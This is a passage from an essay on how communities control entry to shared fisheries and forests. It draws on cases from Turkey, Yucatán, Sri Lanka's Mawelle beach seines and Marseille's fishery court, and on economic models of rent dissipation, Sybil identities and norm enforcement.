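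The total catch at Bodrum stayed about the same, while the catch per unit of effort fell sharply. Users competed away the surplus that the fishery could have given them, a loss economists call rent dissipation. Bodrum is therefore good evidence that open entry can destroy a fishery's profits, but not that it depleted the fish stock.

In Izmir, the coast guard patrolled the bay and trawlers caused little trouble, but demand for fresh fish from the city's more than one million people drew in too many boats. Several cooperatives each served a different kind of fisher, and most were in conflict with at least one other. Nobody had the authority to make rules for all of them.

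Ostrom blamed several causes. The groups were large, and their members used different gear and wanted different things, so almost any limit would have favoured some over others. The state also gave them no easy way to reach an agreement that somebody would enforce. National law required every fisher to have a licence but did not limit the number of licences, and the ministry responsible for the rules employed nobody to enforce them.

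Alanya's fishers lived under the same law. Their annual list included everyone with a licence, so the rotation limited where people fished but not how many could join. They could protect a site from a cheat. They also gave the mayor and the local police a copy of the agreement each year, which made it look official. But Ostrom's account doesn't show that they could have refused a few hundred new licence holders. Alanya may have succeeded partly because few people tried to enter.

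Another Turkish community had a much firmer right. The SES Library, an online collection of case studies at Arizona State University, describes the Ayvalık-Haylazlı lagoon on the Mediterranean coast, where the law gave one cooperative exclusive rights to the fish. Its members decided who could fish and with what gear, and they patrolled the boundary. When Berkes studied the lagoon, the catch was still well within sustainable limits.

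Large, divided groups can also be helped. At Gökova Bay, near Bodrum, fishing cooperatives later worked with officials, scientists and conservation groups to set up no-fishing zones patrolled by marine rangers. According to the American Fisheries Society's *From Catastrophe to Recovery*, groupers and other predatory fish increased in the zones, and average income per vessel reached a record high. The zones were closed to locals as well as outsiders, so they are evidence for enforcement rather than for excluding outsiders.

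### Sea cucumbers in Yucatán

In 2010 Chinese buyers came to the fishing towns of Yucatán, in southeastern Mexico, looking for sea cucumbers, which sell for high prices in Asia. Bennett's doctoral dissertation, *Small-scale Fisheries and the Global Economy* (2016), compared how two of these towns responded. The rules on who could fish broke down in Celestún but became stricter in Río Lagartos.

Bennett traced the difference to who owned the boats. Most fishers in Celestún worked for one of 81 patrons, local businesspeople who own boats, lend money to crews and buy their catch. The town's three cooperatives had 31 members between them. In Río Lagartos, just over half the fishers belonged to two large cooperatives, and the town had only nine patrons.

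Like Hardin's herder, a patron who adds a boat keeps the profit, while everyone who fishes there shares the damage. In a cooperative, the members share the profit as well. If there were 100 members, each would receive about a hundredth of what an extra boat earned, and all of them would have to fish alongside it. Cooperative members therefore gain less than a patron would from bringing in outsiders, and have more reason to keep them out.

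In Celestún, patrons put up signs advertising for divers and let the newcomers sleep in their warehouses. A town hall official estimated that the number of divers had risen from about 50 to almost 1,000, including migrants. If that is right, the average doubling time was less than a year. The cooperatives tried to blockade the marina to stop boats without permits from leaving. The illegal fishers responded with their own blockade and announced that either everyone would fish or nobody would. A group of women, most of them married to cooperative members, reported illegal processing camps to the authorities until some of the group took bribes from patrons.

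The patrons of Río Lagartos were just as willing to hire outsiders. About 49% of their workers came from elsewhere, compared with 23% in Celestún. But the cooperatives there were strong enough to stop them. In April 2013 one patron brought in more than 200 people by bus and van. Over 300 cooperative members, with help from the local authorities, sent them home before they had fished for a day. The following February, outside crews arrived by sea, and the members tied more than 50 boats together to block the narrow channel into town overnight. Crews that wanted to turn back first had to throw away their ice, without which a catch would spoil. Later that year the cooperatives barred their own members from hiring any diver who had not worked with them for three years in a row.

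These defences worked against crews who had to come through the town, but poachers who stayed offshore and had no ties to a local patron were much harder to stop. At first, patrols of 6 to 15 cooperative boats seized poaching vessels and handed them to the authorities. Then the poachers came in larger numbers and carried guns. On 8 June 2014 a patrol of 14 boats met more than 40 poaching boats. The poachers burned two of the patrol's boats and kidnapped two of its members. Local people blocked the main road in protest, and the state government responded with police, a patrol boat and daily flights. The poachers disappeared for a while, and the two kidnapped members came back injured. By October the government's effort had faded and the fishers had given up their patrols as too dangerous. They reported sometimes seeing hundreds of poachers at sea.

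So market pressure strengthened one town's institutions for about a year, but not enough to protect the resource. In *Local Institutional Responses to Global Market Pressures*, the published version of the study, Bennett and Basurto (2018) hypothesize that ownership will have similar effects in other small fisheries, but two towns are not enough evidence to settle the question. Río Lagartos had a narrow channel it could block. It also had time to watch what was happening along the coast, since it received its first commercial permits in 2013 and Celestún received its first permits in 2010.

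Evidence from Sisal, another port in Yucatán, is less favorable to cooperatives. *Ungovernable systems* (Pedroza-Gutiérrez and López-Rocha, 2021) reports that in the 2012 season, six boats fished there without a permit for every boat that had one. Local fishers had little experience of diving, so buyers brought in divers from other states. Some cooperatives sold their official catch documents to the highest bidder, which let buyers pass off illegal sea cucumbers as legal. Others were cooperatives only on paper, set up by a private owner to obtain a permit. The government suspended the fishery in 2019. Pedroza-Gutiérrez and López-Rocha recommend regulating buyers and exporters instead of fishers. Everyone they interviewed agreed that only three or four local buyers controlled the trade, so there would be far fewer people to watch.

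Cooperatives may also become less common relative to patrons as markets grow. In *Cooperative and noncooperative strategies for small-scale fisheries' self-governance in the globalization era*, Basurto, Bennett and colleagues (2013) expect cooperatives to form mainly in isolated places, where selling the catch is expensive, and patrons to become more common as coasts develop. If they are right, the places that face the most outsiders will often be the least able to keep them out.

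### What exclusion depended on

The communities that controlled entry did so with different combinations of law, geography and force.

| Place | Legal right to exclude | Geography | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Peñasco, 2002–2004 | None | Coastal reserves easy to watch, island remote | Divers, with informal official help | Worked for two years, then failed within two months |
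| Punta Chueca | Exclusive rights from 1975 | Narrow, shallow channel | Armed guard and Seri crew members | Entry controlled from the mid-1980s |
| Kino Bay | Permits with no cap on boats | Wide, open bay | Very little | Outside boats kept coming |
| Bodrum | Licences with no cap, trawlers banned near shore | Open coast | Rare | Profits disappeared |
| Celestún | Limited permits and quotas | Large, crowded marina | Small cooperatives | Failed |
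| Río Lagartos | Limited permits and quotas | Narrow channel into town, open sea beyond | Large cooperatives, with occasional state help | Stopped hired crews but not armed poachers |

A community with a legal right to exclude outsiders still had to enforce it. The Seri had this right for a decade before they used it, and in Yucatán permits meant little where nobody checked them. But having the right made it legitimate to use force. The divers of Puerto Peñasco confronted intruders but risked prosecution if they removed them by force, a risk the Seri did not face when they turned a boat away.

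Geography determined how much force a community needed. A few people can watch a channel, but guarding open water takes boats, fuel and time away from fishing. The patrols at Río Lagartos could deal with a few poachers, but not with 40 boats at once. Unless the state sends help, a fast enough rise in the number of intruders will exceed the capacity of a community's defences, even if the community has every right to exclude them.

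People may also stop defending a resource just as it becomes more valuable. Pearl Lagoon, on Nicaragua's Atlantic coast, bans boats from other municipalities, but the local government can afford to patrol only when somebody complains. A road reached the area in 2007, and between 2010 and 2012 the price of fish rose by 40 to 65%. Stevens, Frank and Kramer (2015), in *Do Social Networks Influence Small-Scale Fishermen’s Enforcement of Sea Tenure?*, interviewed the same fishermen in four communities in 2011 and 2012 and asked whether they had confronted or reported outsiders. The average number of such actions fell in all four communities, although in one the change was small enough to be chance. The comparison accounted for whether the men had encountered outsiders, so a fall in the number of intruders is unlikely to explain it. Two years of interviews can't establish the cause, but a fisherman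 has a reason to leave enforcement to others, because he takes all the risk of confronting an armed or angry stranger and shares the benefit with everyone who fishes in the lagoon.

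## When existing users multiply their own claims

A community that excludes all outsiders can still have too many claims on its resource, because its members can add more. This happened on the southern coast of Sri Lanka in the mid-twentieth century, where villagers fished with large nets hauled from the beach. Each net gave its owners a place in the queue to fish, so families built more nets, even though this didn't increase the village's total catch. This case is the closest human precedent for a firm that copies itself, since much of the growth in nets came from people who already had the right to fish there.

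### Head-count rules

A head-count rule, such as Alanya's rotation, gives each registered user, boat or net an equal share or turn. *The padu system of community-based fisheries management* (Lobe and Berkes, 2004) describes another on Vallarpadam Island in Kerala, where a defined group of rights holders from particular castes used a lottery to allocate shrimp-fishing sites. Such rules are easy to run because nobody has to measure the stock or weigh anyone's catch, and everybody can see whose turn it is.

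FAO's *Strict access rules but no conservation*, another chapter of Baland and Platteau's book, explains when communities adopt access rules. A coast with m good fishing spots, each with time for h crews of n members a day, has room for m × h × n fishers. Once more people than that want to fish, villagers usually shut out strangers and share the spots among themselves, often by rotation. Baland and Platteau cite Edella Schlager, who compared thirty fisheries and found that fishing groups were usually good at allocating spots but failed to deal with the harm boats do to one another by competing for scarce fish in open water.

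How easily people can exploit a head-count rule depends on what it counts. A family needs a generation to add a person, but it can add a boat or net by buying one. Adding a name to a list can be even cheaper. At Marseille, for example, outsiders posed as fishermen to claim shares.

Suppose 20 owners have one net each, and the nets take turns. An owner who builds a second net raises his share of the turns from 1 in 20 to 2 in 21, which is almost double, and the other 19 lose what he gains. If the others all build a second net too, everyone is back to 1 turn in 20 and has paid for an unnecessary net.

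### The beach seines of Mawelle

The anthropologist Paul Alexander studied a fishing village where existing users multiplied their own claims. The village is called Mawelle in Ostrom (1990), *Governing the Commons*, and Gahavälla in the part of Baland and Platteau's book that FAO hosts, but both accounts cite the same pages of Alexander's 1982 study. Most of its roughly 300 fishers used beach seines, nets about half a mile long that a boat sets in an arc and men on the beach haul in by hand. Beach seines were Ceylon's main fishing gear in the 1950s, when they landed 35 to 40% of the country's fish, according to *Ceylon's Beach Seine Fishery*, a government bulletin by Canagaratnam and Medcof (1956).

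A net cost about three times an average household's yearly income and lasted around five years. It took at least eight men to haul, so each net had eight shares. Each shareholder did an eighth of the work and received an eighth of the money.

The beach had room for two nets at a time, one by the harbour and one by the rocks. The harbour side gave the biggest hauls, while the rocky side was more reliable when fish were scarce. The first haul of the morning was usually the largest and sold at the best price. The villagers therefore used the nets in a fixed order. Each net moved up the order until it had the dawn haul on the harbour side, and then the one by the rocks. Three men were murdered in the village during Alexander's stay, but he never saw a dispute about this order.

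The system worked well with about 20 nets. But because of an earlier labour shortage, the fishing families had encouraged their sons-in-law to settle in Mawelle and buy shares. By 1931 a second generation was growing up and wanted shares too. In Alexander's calculation, twenty nets had 160 shares, so a father with one share received 1/160 of the yearly catch. If his two sons inherited it jointly, each would get 1/320. If one son inherited it and the other got a new share by helping to build a twenty-first net, each would get 1/168. That would nearly double the brothers' income and reduce every other shareholder's by about 5%.

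Nobody objected at first. As Baland and Platteau explain, the villagers' rules of access served to stop outsiders from building nets and did not limit how many the insiders built. Before 1940, every man who fished with the seines had his right by descent or marriage. The number of nets grew anyway:

| Year | Nets | One share's part of the catch | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the growth | About 20 | 1/160 | The rotation developed |
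| 1933 | 32 | 1/256 | A new law froze the number of nets |
| 1945 | 71 | 1/568 | Nobody had enforced the law, and fish prices had risen |
| 1946 | 77 | 1/616 | An official agreed to enforce a limit |
| Early 1960s | 84 | 1/672 | Seven nets had got past the limit |
| 1966 | 108 | 1/864 | Two politically connected factions had added 24 nets |
| 1971 | 99 | 1/792 | Rival factions had burned some nets |

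The third column assumes eight shares in every net. The net counts come from Ostrom.

The 1933 law made matters worse. It froze the number of nets, but the government did not enforce the freeze. The law also let people without inherited rights buy shares in existing nets, and after 1940 many of the buyers were outsiders. A new road and a nearby ice factory made it possible to sell fresh fish in distant markets, and prices rose fourfold between 1938 and 1941.

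The fishers understood what was happening. In 1940, 1942 and 1945, they petitioned the government to enforce the limit. A fourth petition succeeded in 1946, after the village's three largest shareholders had changed sides and supported it.

That limit mostly held until 1964, when an entrepreneur named David Mahattea, who was finding it hard to buy shares, asked the local member of parliament for permission to build new nets. The district revenue officer refused at first. On the day of the annual registration, four of Mahattea's followers brought nets borrowed from a nearby village, and after much conflict the officer ordered the nets registered. A rival faction leader then backed the opposition's candidate, who won the next election and let him add nets as well.

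The other fishers found a way to keep the new nets from getting a turn. The new nets were numbers 85 to 108, and one family owned shares in both net 84 and net 1. After net 83 had fished, the family held back net 84 and launched net 1, which restarted the cycle before the new nets could fish. They did this twice. In 1966 the crews of net 1 and net 85 launched at the same time and fought at sea, and armed police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns. The government then froze the number of nets at 108.

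### What the extra nets cost

The race probably did the fish little harm. Baland and Platteau say that beach seines could not cause biological overfishing. Canagaratnam and Medcof reasoned that the nets reached only a narrow strip near the shore, which left plenty of fish elsewhere to breed. Net owners told them that catches had been falling for years, but the country had no reliable statistics to check this. Mawelle is therefore a case of rent dissipation, like Bodrum.

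Ostrom reports that 20 to 30 nets would have been enough. The village had about 100, so the average net was used only seven times in 1971. If an idle net wears out as quickly as one in use, the 70 to 80 surplus nets cost the village the equivalent of 42 to 48 household incomes every year.

Small owners suffered most. By 1971 a share earned about a fifth of what it would have earned with 20 nets and the same total catch, so an owner needed five shares to keep 1/160 of the catch. Alexander wrote that small shareholders were "forced to join in the construction of new nets" to keep what they had. Each net now fished in the peak season only about one year in three, and in the other two years one share paid less than a family needed to live on. Anyone who could afford shares in several nets, well spaced in the fishing order, had a good turn every year. Alexander calculated that the best holding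 for a man who worked his own shares was 6.5 shares, but 58% of the fishers had five or fewer.

Many poor owners sold their shares, and some ended up working for wages on shares they had once owned. In Mawelle the buyers were several large owners and faction leaders. In many other villages, especially those closer to markets, one or two people came to own all the nets. According to the abstract of *Sri Lankan Fishermen* (Alexander and Parthasarathy, 1995), a later edition of Alexander's book, entrepreneurs took control of the shares, which impoverished the fishermen and set off violent conflicts between factions. Baland and Platteau add that the labourers' position improved only when more productive gear replaced the seines. Nylon nets and outboard motors had begun to arrive in the early 1960s, according to SAMUDRA Report's *Fishing in a Fuzzy Era* (2024).

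The number of nets at Mawelle took about ten years to double between 1933 and 1945, compared with 15 months for Maine's urchin landings. Mawelle's fishers had time to see the problem and agree on a remedy, but they lacked the power to enforce it, so a shorter rule lag would not have helped them much.

### Why owners build nets that catch nothing

A simple model can show how far such a race might go. It is an illustration and does not estimate what happened in Mawelle. Suppose n identical owners share a yearly catch worth V in proportion to the nets they own, and each net costs k a year. If an owner has x nets and there are X nets in all, the owner earns

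Vx/X − kx

Another net is worth building as long as it adds more than k to the owner's income. The owner stops when V(X − x)/X² = k. Since the owners are identical, X = nx, and the number of nets each of them builds is

x = V(n − 1)/(n²k)

Multiplying by n owners and by the cost k gives the group's total spending on nets, V(n − 1)/n. The cost of a net has dropped out of this expression. Economists call such a race a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. With ten owners and a catch worth 1,000, it gives these results:

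| Yearly cost of one net | Nets per owner | Nets in all | Total spent on nets | Left for the ten owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 10 | 900 | 100 |
| 9 | 10 | 100 | 900 | 100 |
| 0.09 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 900 | 100 |

The owners lose 90% of the value whatever a net costs. If nets are cheaper, the owners just buy more of them, and the number grows without limit as the cost approaches zero. If every copy of a firm counted as a separate user of a commons, cheaper copying would have the same effect. The loss does depend on the number of owners. Two would waste half the value and a hundred would waste 99%, while a single owner would waste nothing, because he would only be taking turns from himself. Baland and Platteau see this as an advantage of monopoly once shared control has broken down. Monopoly did not necessarily help the fishers, since the only employer on a beach could keep wages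 low.

The model assumes that the total catch stays the same however many nets there are. Every net therefore counts as waste, whereas a real village needs some nets to catch anything. The model also assumes that owners decide separately, can borrow as much as they like and can buy a fraction of a net, and that nobody can refuse to register a net. Mawelle's families could not borrow freely, which is probably one reason the race took decades. If the ten owners could make a binding agreement, they would stop at the few nets they needed.

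### Cheap identities

Computer scientists know a version of this problem in which the extra users are fake. Some networks protect a file by storing copies on several computers, or check a result by asking several computers for it. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), pointed out that this protection fails if one computer poses as many. He wanted to know whether a network of strangers could prevent it without a central authority to certify who is who. The only direct test is to set each identity a task that one computer could not do for several identities at once, such as solving a puzzle within a short time. Douceur proved that such tests have serious limits:

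- A computer with ten times the resources of the weakest participant can pass as ten participants.
- If the tests take place at different times, one computer can pass as any number of participants, because it can use the same resources again for each test.
- If existing participants can vouch for new ones, a large enough group of fakes can vouch for as many more as it likes.

Mahattea's followers exploited something close to the second weakness. An official who asks to see a net learns only that the applicant has one that morning. The same net could support a claim in the next village unless somebody inspects both beaches at the same time.

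Douceur concluded that, without an authority, a large network could avoid these attacks only under unrealistic conditions, such as all participants having nearly equal resources. His proofs concern strangers who communicate at a distance. A small village is better protected because its members can recognise one another.

A different defence is to choose a sharing rule that makes splitting pointless. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, studied rules for paying Bitcoin miners for the computing power they contribute. They call a rule Sybil-proof if no miner can gain by dividing its power among several accounts. The table applies three of their rules, and a head-count rule for comparison, to two miners with 4 units of power each, before and after one miner splits its power equally among four accounts.

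| How the rule divides the reward | Share before splitting | Share after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Equally per account (head-count rule) | 50% | 80% |
| By the square root of each account's power | 50% | 67% |
| In proportion to power (Bitcoin's rule) | 50% | 50% |
| By the square of each account's power | 50% | 20% |

The last rule discourages splitting but rewards miners for merging. Chen and colleagues proved that if miners care only about their average reward, the proportional rule is the only one that never charges miners, pays out the whole reward, ignores miners' names, and gives them no reason to split or, in a weak sense, to merge.

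But Mawelle's rotation was already a proportional rule, with the same formula as the model above and nets in place of computing power. An owner gained by building another net, but not by putting an old one under a new name. A Sybil-proof rule therefore stops people from faking claims but not from spending money to produce real ones. To prevent that too, a commons has to give out shares that don't depend on anything a user can make more of. A register of fixed shares does this by dropping the condition that names don't matter, and it needs somebody with the authority to keep it.

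People can also use new names one after another to escape punishment. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large group in which players meet at random and can either cooperate or cheat. If nobody can change names, players can punish a cheat at the next meeting, and almost everybody cooperates. If new names are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer. The remedy, which the paper calls "paying dues", is to treat newcomers badly for a while, so that starting again puts a cheat at a disadvantage. For instance, an online seller may wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods.

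Dues work, but they also burden honest newcomers. If a fraction α of the players leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the group loses α/(2 − α) of the benefit it could have had. The loss is about 5% when a tenth of the players are new each round and 11% when a fifth are. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does significantly better when players sometimes make mistakes. Their proof covers a group of constant size with turnover below 30% a round, so it does not apply to a group that doubles. Still, the formula suggests that the loss from distrust grows as newcomers become more common.

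The three-year rule for hired divers at Río Lagartos was a kind of dues. Mawelle had a different problem, because the people who added nets there had no bad reputation to escape.

### Which remedies hold

The obvious remedy is to limit the total number of claims, and Mawelle provides a rough test. Villagers added 39 nets in the 12 years before 1945, but only seven between the limit of 1946 and the early 1960s, and the owners of those seven got in by offering officials what Ostrom calls inducements. The price of a share kept rising until the mid-1960s, so people still had a reason to build nets. So even an imperfectly enforced limit seems to have cut the number of nets added each year by almost 90%. The limit failed when politicians found they could trade exceptions for support.

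Baland and Platteau disagree with Ostrom about the cause. They give most weight to population growth, but also cite markets and clumsy government intervention. Ostrom blames the government for neither enforcing the limit nor letting the villagers enforce it. The long pause after 1946 supports her explanation, because the number of nets hardly changed even though the pressure on the fishery continued.

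If a limit on nets comes late, too many nets remain. Officials once proposed reducing the number of nets in Mawelle and dividing each into 24 shares instead of eight. The small shareholders opposed this, apparently because they expected endless arguments about how to merge the nets and thought a crew of 24 was too big to work well.

Fixed shares in the resource itself avoid some of these difficulties. In several groundwater basins near Los Angeles, pumpers went to court to establish rights to definite quantities of water, and a court-appointed watermaster records how much they take. A company there that split in two would have to split its water right as well. In parts of Sri Lanka, the government leased a stretch of beach to a single net owner, who would have gained no extra turns from a second net. But Canagaratnam and Medcof thought such protection had made seine owners complacent about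 a method that caught little more than two pounds of fish per man-hour. The first allocation is also a weak point, because people who expect officials to count nets on a certain day have a reason to build more before then.

If the shares are tradable, as the California rights are, newcomers can buy in without reducing anyone else's share. In Mawelle, trading began while the number of nets was still growing, so buyers had no protection against dilution, and poor owners sold because their shares had lost value. Trade alone did nothing to stop the race. Even with a firm limit, trade could still concentrate ownership among a few owners, which a community may mind as much as the waste.

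Verified ownership means counting real owners instead of nets or names. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate fake identities, but somebody usually has to check people by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive. Friedman and Resnick proposed an authority that issues each person one identifier for life in a given community, using encryption so that the authority does not learn which identifier belongs to whom. Ford and Strauss (2008) suggested handing out online identities at parties, since a person can attend only one at a time. A firm made of software cannot attend in person, so a check on copied firms would have to trace each copy to the person or company that controls it.

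Tracing control can be hard even in a village. Everybody in Mawelle probably knew who owned which share, and a rule of one turn per owner would have left owners no reason to build a second net in their own names. But the faction leaders had loyal followers who could have held nets for them. Mahattea registered his first four nets through such followers.

In the model, an entry fee on every net affects the owners' decisions in the same way as a higher building cost. Where a net costs 9, a yearly fee of 81 would reduce the number of nets from 100 to 10. The owners would still pay 900 in total, but 810 of that would be fees, which the community could return to them in equal shares. They would then keep about 90% of the catch's value instead of 10%, although expecting a refund would weaken the fee's effect slightly. The fee would still limit the number of nets if they became almost free to build,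 because it would then be nearly the whole cost of a claim.

The model, however, assumes that all owners are equally rich, which real users are not. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which poor players value money a hundred times as much as rich ones. Cheating once gains a player 1 unit of benefit, so a fee must be at least 100 to deter the rich. That fee is worth 100 units of benefit to a poor player, who expects to gain only about 10 from taking part and so would stay away. A fee low enough for the poor would not stop the rich from cheating and coming back. In a fishery like Mawelle's, a flat fee could likewise push out owners with a single share while wealthy investors went on adding nets.

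## When newcomers do not share the norms

The people who added nets at Mawelle knew the rotation well and used it to their advantage. Newcomers from elsewhere can cause a different problem, because they may not know the local norms or may not feel bound by them. This matters even where the written rules are good, since no village can watch every user all the time.

### How norms restrain people

Norms work mainly through other people's opinions and expectations. In a settled community, a man who takes too much gets a bad reputation, and his neighbours may no longer want to crew his boat. Nobody knows a stranger's record, and a stranger who leaves after one season never suffers for a bad one. Similarly, shame worked on the local divers at Puerto Peñasco but not on visitors who never came to their meetings.

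Small fines also deter visitors less, because someone with no local standing can treat a fine as the price of a good catch. Even strangers who follow the rules make residents less confident that others will comply, because residents cannot tell in advance which strangers will.

### How fast newcomers can learn

Newcomers can learn the norms, so the damage depends partly on whether they learn faster than others arrive. Suppose that untrained users learn at a rate λ, that the number of users grows at a rate g, and that every new user starts untrained. If x is the share of users who have learned the norms, then

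dx/dt = λ(1 − x) − gx

Learning raises the share and growth dilutes it. The two effects balance when

x = λ/(λ + g)

If newcomers take five years to learn on average, λ is 0.2 a year. Yearly doubling means g = 0.69, and weekly doubling means g = 36.

| Growth in the number of users | Trained share after one year, starting from 100% | Trained share in the long run | Long-run share if newcomers learn only from trained users |
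|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 98% | 91% | 90% |
| Doubling every year | 54% | 22% | 0% |
| Doubling every week | Under 1% | Under 1% | 0% |

The last column assumes instead that newcomers learn the norms only from people who already follow them, so learning slows as those people become scarce. The trained share then settles at 1 − g/λ, or at zero if g is larger than λ. If learning takes five years, the norms would die out if the number of users doubled faster than about every three and a half years. Human communities rarely grow that fast for long. Copied firms might, although a copy that started with the original's norms would need no training.

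The share of users who must be trained depends on the resource. *Impact of resource availability and conformity effect on sustainability of common-pool resources* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) models a commons in which some users hold back and others do not. An average harvest rate of 1 just exhausts the resource. If restrained users harvest at 0.7 and the others at 1.5, at least 62.5% must hold back to keep the average below 1. Across the four combinations of rates simulated, the required share ranged from 12.5% to 62.5%. When people copied the majority, it was always at least 50%.

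A trained share of 91% passes all of these tests, while a share of 22% passes only the easiest. The comparison understates the risk for fast-growing groups because the model holds the number of users constant. In a real commons, a growing number of users can take too much even if they all follow the old norms.

In a harsher version of the model, users steadily switch to overuse because it is more profitable. The resource then always runs out, whatever share of users held back at the start. Training is therefore not enough unless something also makes overuse unprofitable.

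### How sanctions keep restraint alive, and when they fail

Sethi and Somanathan (1996), in *The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use*, explained how ordinary users could punish cheats themselves. The difficulty, as at Pearl Lagoon, is that a purely selfish user would leave the punishment to others.

Their model has three types of user. Cooperators take little and leave cheats alone. Enforcers also take little, but they punish everyone who overuses the resource. Defectors overuse it and punish nobody. Let G be the extra income from overuse, δ the harm that one enforcer does to a defector, and γ what it costs an enforcer to punish one defector. If there are E enforcers and D defectors, then compared with a cooperator

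- a defector earns G − δE more
- an enforcer earns γD less

People gradually copy whichever behaviour brings the greater benefit. Overuse leaves a person worse off as long as δE is larger than G, so a group with enough enforcers is stable. Enforcers can persist in such a group because they lose nothing when there is nobody to punish. A group of only defectors is also stable, because a lone enforcer would lose a lot by punishing and change little.

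A worked example shows what newcomers do to such a group. Take 40 users, half of them enforcers, with G = 10, δ = 1 and γ = 0.2. Overuse pays only if there are fewer than ten enforcers. Newcomers all begin as defectors and then copy what pays, like everybody else. (In the full model G falls as overuse spreads, but here it stays fixed.)

| Newcomers | How they arrive | Enforcers in the end | Result |
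|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All at once | 22 | Everyone holds back |
| 35 | All at once | 14 | Everyone holds back |
| 36 | All at once | 0 | Everyone overuses |
| 40 | Five at a time, each group settling in before the next | 28 | Everyone holds back |

The pace at which newcomers arrive can matter more than their total number. Restraint is complete when 35 arrive together but disappears when 36 do. With 36, each enforcer has 36 people to punish, and enforcers give up faster than the newcomers reform. Once fewer than ten enforcers are left, overuse becomes more rewarding than restraint and spreads to the residents. Forty newcomers arriving in groups of five don't cause this collapse, because punishing five people is a small burden and some of the newcomers become enforcers themselves.

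Even in the gradual case, enforcers fall from half of the group to about a third. Sethi and Somanathan found that in a group of constant size, the norm eventually collapses if every replacement starts out as a defector, but it can last if the replacements are a mixture. In their numerical example with ten users, the replacements were split equally among defectors, cooperators and enforcers, and defectors made up less than 1% of the group at every replacement rate they tried.

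The model implies that conditions in a real commons can worsen for years without any change in behaviour, and that the norm can then collapse quickly. Higher prices and better gear raise G, and a larger, more anonymous group probably lowers δ. If these changes later reverse, restraint does not return, because universal overuse is also stable. Outsiders beyond the reach of local sanctions are especially dangerous because their δ is close to zero.

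Sethi and Somanathan illustrate this with the forests of Kumaun in northern India. Before the British conquest of 1815, nearly every forest belonged to a village, and village norms governed its use. The colonial government took over large areas between 1911 and 1917 to manage timber for railways, which led to mass protests and huge fires. In 1925 it gave in and opened the less valuable oak forests to "all bona fide residents of Kumaun". Villagers could now legally cut in their neighbours' forests. In 1931 the conservator of forests, E. A. Smythies, wrote that the oak was "melting away in Kumaun like an iceberg on the equator".

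The Kumaun case supports the model's claim about immunity from sanctions, but the people who cut the oaks were neighbours who knew the customs. A norm can therefore fail even without newcomers if users no longer have to fear sanctions from the people whose forest it is.

The model leaves out one important defence, which is that users can create new institutions, such as a court or a paid guard, when the norm begins to fail. Sethi and Somanathan acknowledge this limit. However, the fishermen of Marseille already had a court, and it did not protect them.

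### The fishery court of Marseille

*Managing the Fishery Commons at Marseille* (Grisel, 2019) uses archives going back to the thirteenth century to study the Prud'homie de pêche, a body through which the city's fishermen governed themselves. Thirty-two other fisheries on the French Mediterranean coast copied it. Each year after Christmas, the fishermen elected four leaders from among themselves, who proposed rules, policed the fishery and judged disputes.

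A fisherman with a complaint put two coins in a box, and his opponent then had to appear the following Sunday after mass. The Prud'homie's judges heard both men and ruled at once. Most losers complied, because they did not want their neighbours to shun them. The Prud'homie also ran a queue for the best places to fish with shore nets. Every evening the ship's boys went from house to house to find out which crew was next.

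Grisel checked the Prud'homie against Ostrom's eight design principles and found that it met them all:

- It governed only fishermen in a defined territory, which covered more than 20 miles of coast.
- It adapted its rules to local fish and gear.
- The fishermen voted on rules and elected the judges.
- The Prud'homie monitored compliance.
- Penalties ranged from public criticism to fines, loss of the vote and expulsion.
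- The Sunday court settled disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The French state recognised its autonomy and barred appeals to the royal courts.
- Rules for particular kinds of fishing sat within the wider system.

The Prud'homie was nevertheless in poor condition by the 1720s. A century earlier it had invested in enormous tuna traps that ordinary fishermen could not afford. Its debts grew from 6,750 livres in 1625 to 327,789 in 1726, partly because of lawsuits over the traps. Some of its leaders had also put their own profit first. In 1659 the man who leased the traps made a side agreement with 31 people, including all the serving judges and one judge's four-year-old son. Plague struck the port between 1720 and 1722, and in 1725 the Prud'homie introduced a tax on fish sales, the "half-share", to repair its finances.

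Fishermen from Catalonia began to settle in Marseille around this time. They used the palangre, a long floating line with many baited hooks. Local fishermen used it too, but the Catalans' hooks were smaller and caught younger fish. Their narrow, fast boats could also work farther from shore. They refused to pay the half-share. They also fished on Sundays, when everyone else was at mass or in court, and by Sunday night they had taken the best places.

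The Prud'homie first tried to drive the Catalans out. It banned small hooks and renewed the ban when the Catalans ignored it. By 1735 it was asking the navy ministry to make them use the same boats, nets and crew sizes as the locals, hoping the expense would make them leave. It also tried to keep them away from the places where local fishermen dried their nets. None of this worked. The city liked the Catalans' fish, and in 1761 a treaty between France and Spain confirmed their right to come.

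The Prud'homie then tried to bring the Catalans under its rules, while still harassing them. It sued them in the royal courts, gave tuna to officials and hired one of the best-known lawyers in France. The King's Council issued at least five decisions on the Prud'homie's powers over the Catalans between 1738 and 1786. A law of December 1790 finally gave the Prud'homie what it wanted by requiring the Catalans to pay the tax and obey its court. In return, they gained the same rights as local fishermen, including the right to stand for election. But France was in the middle of a revolution, and the law had little effect. In 1817 the Catalans were still a separate community and disobeying the rules.

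The dispute also divided the local fishermen. Many of them made good money selling the Catalan crews the sardines they needed for bait, and when the Prud'homie tried to ban the trade, its own members objected. In 1786 the Crown offered a free boat, three years without the half-share and exemption from military service to local men who would take up the palangre, but the scheme failed.

The Catalans came to the port in small numbers. Notaries' records show 39 Catalan fishermen arriving between 1722 and 1792. The Prud'homie claimed in 1787 that there were 812, which Grisel calls an exaggeration. He counted 115 Catalan and 683 local fishermen for 1816 to 1818, so Catalans made up around 14% of the total about a century after the first arrivals.

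At that pace, the trained-share formula predicts hardly any loss of norms. Yet in 1826 the police listed 117 Catalan fishermen, 83 of whom had been born in Marseille, and the conflict had lasted for generations. The formula fails here because the Catalans knew the rules and chose not to follow them. According to the Prud'homie, they admitted that they owed the tax. Their rate of learning was close to zero because they had their own neighbourhood, their own crews and plenty of customers, so they lost little if the local fishermen shunned them.

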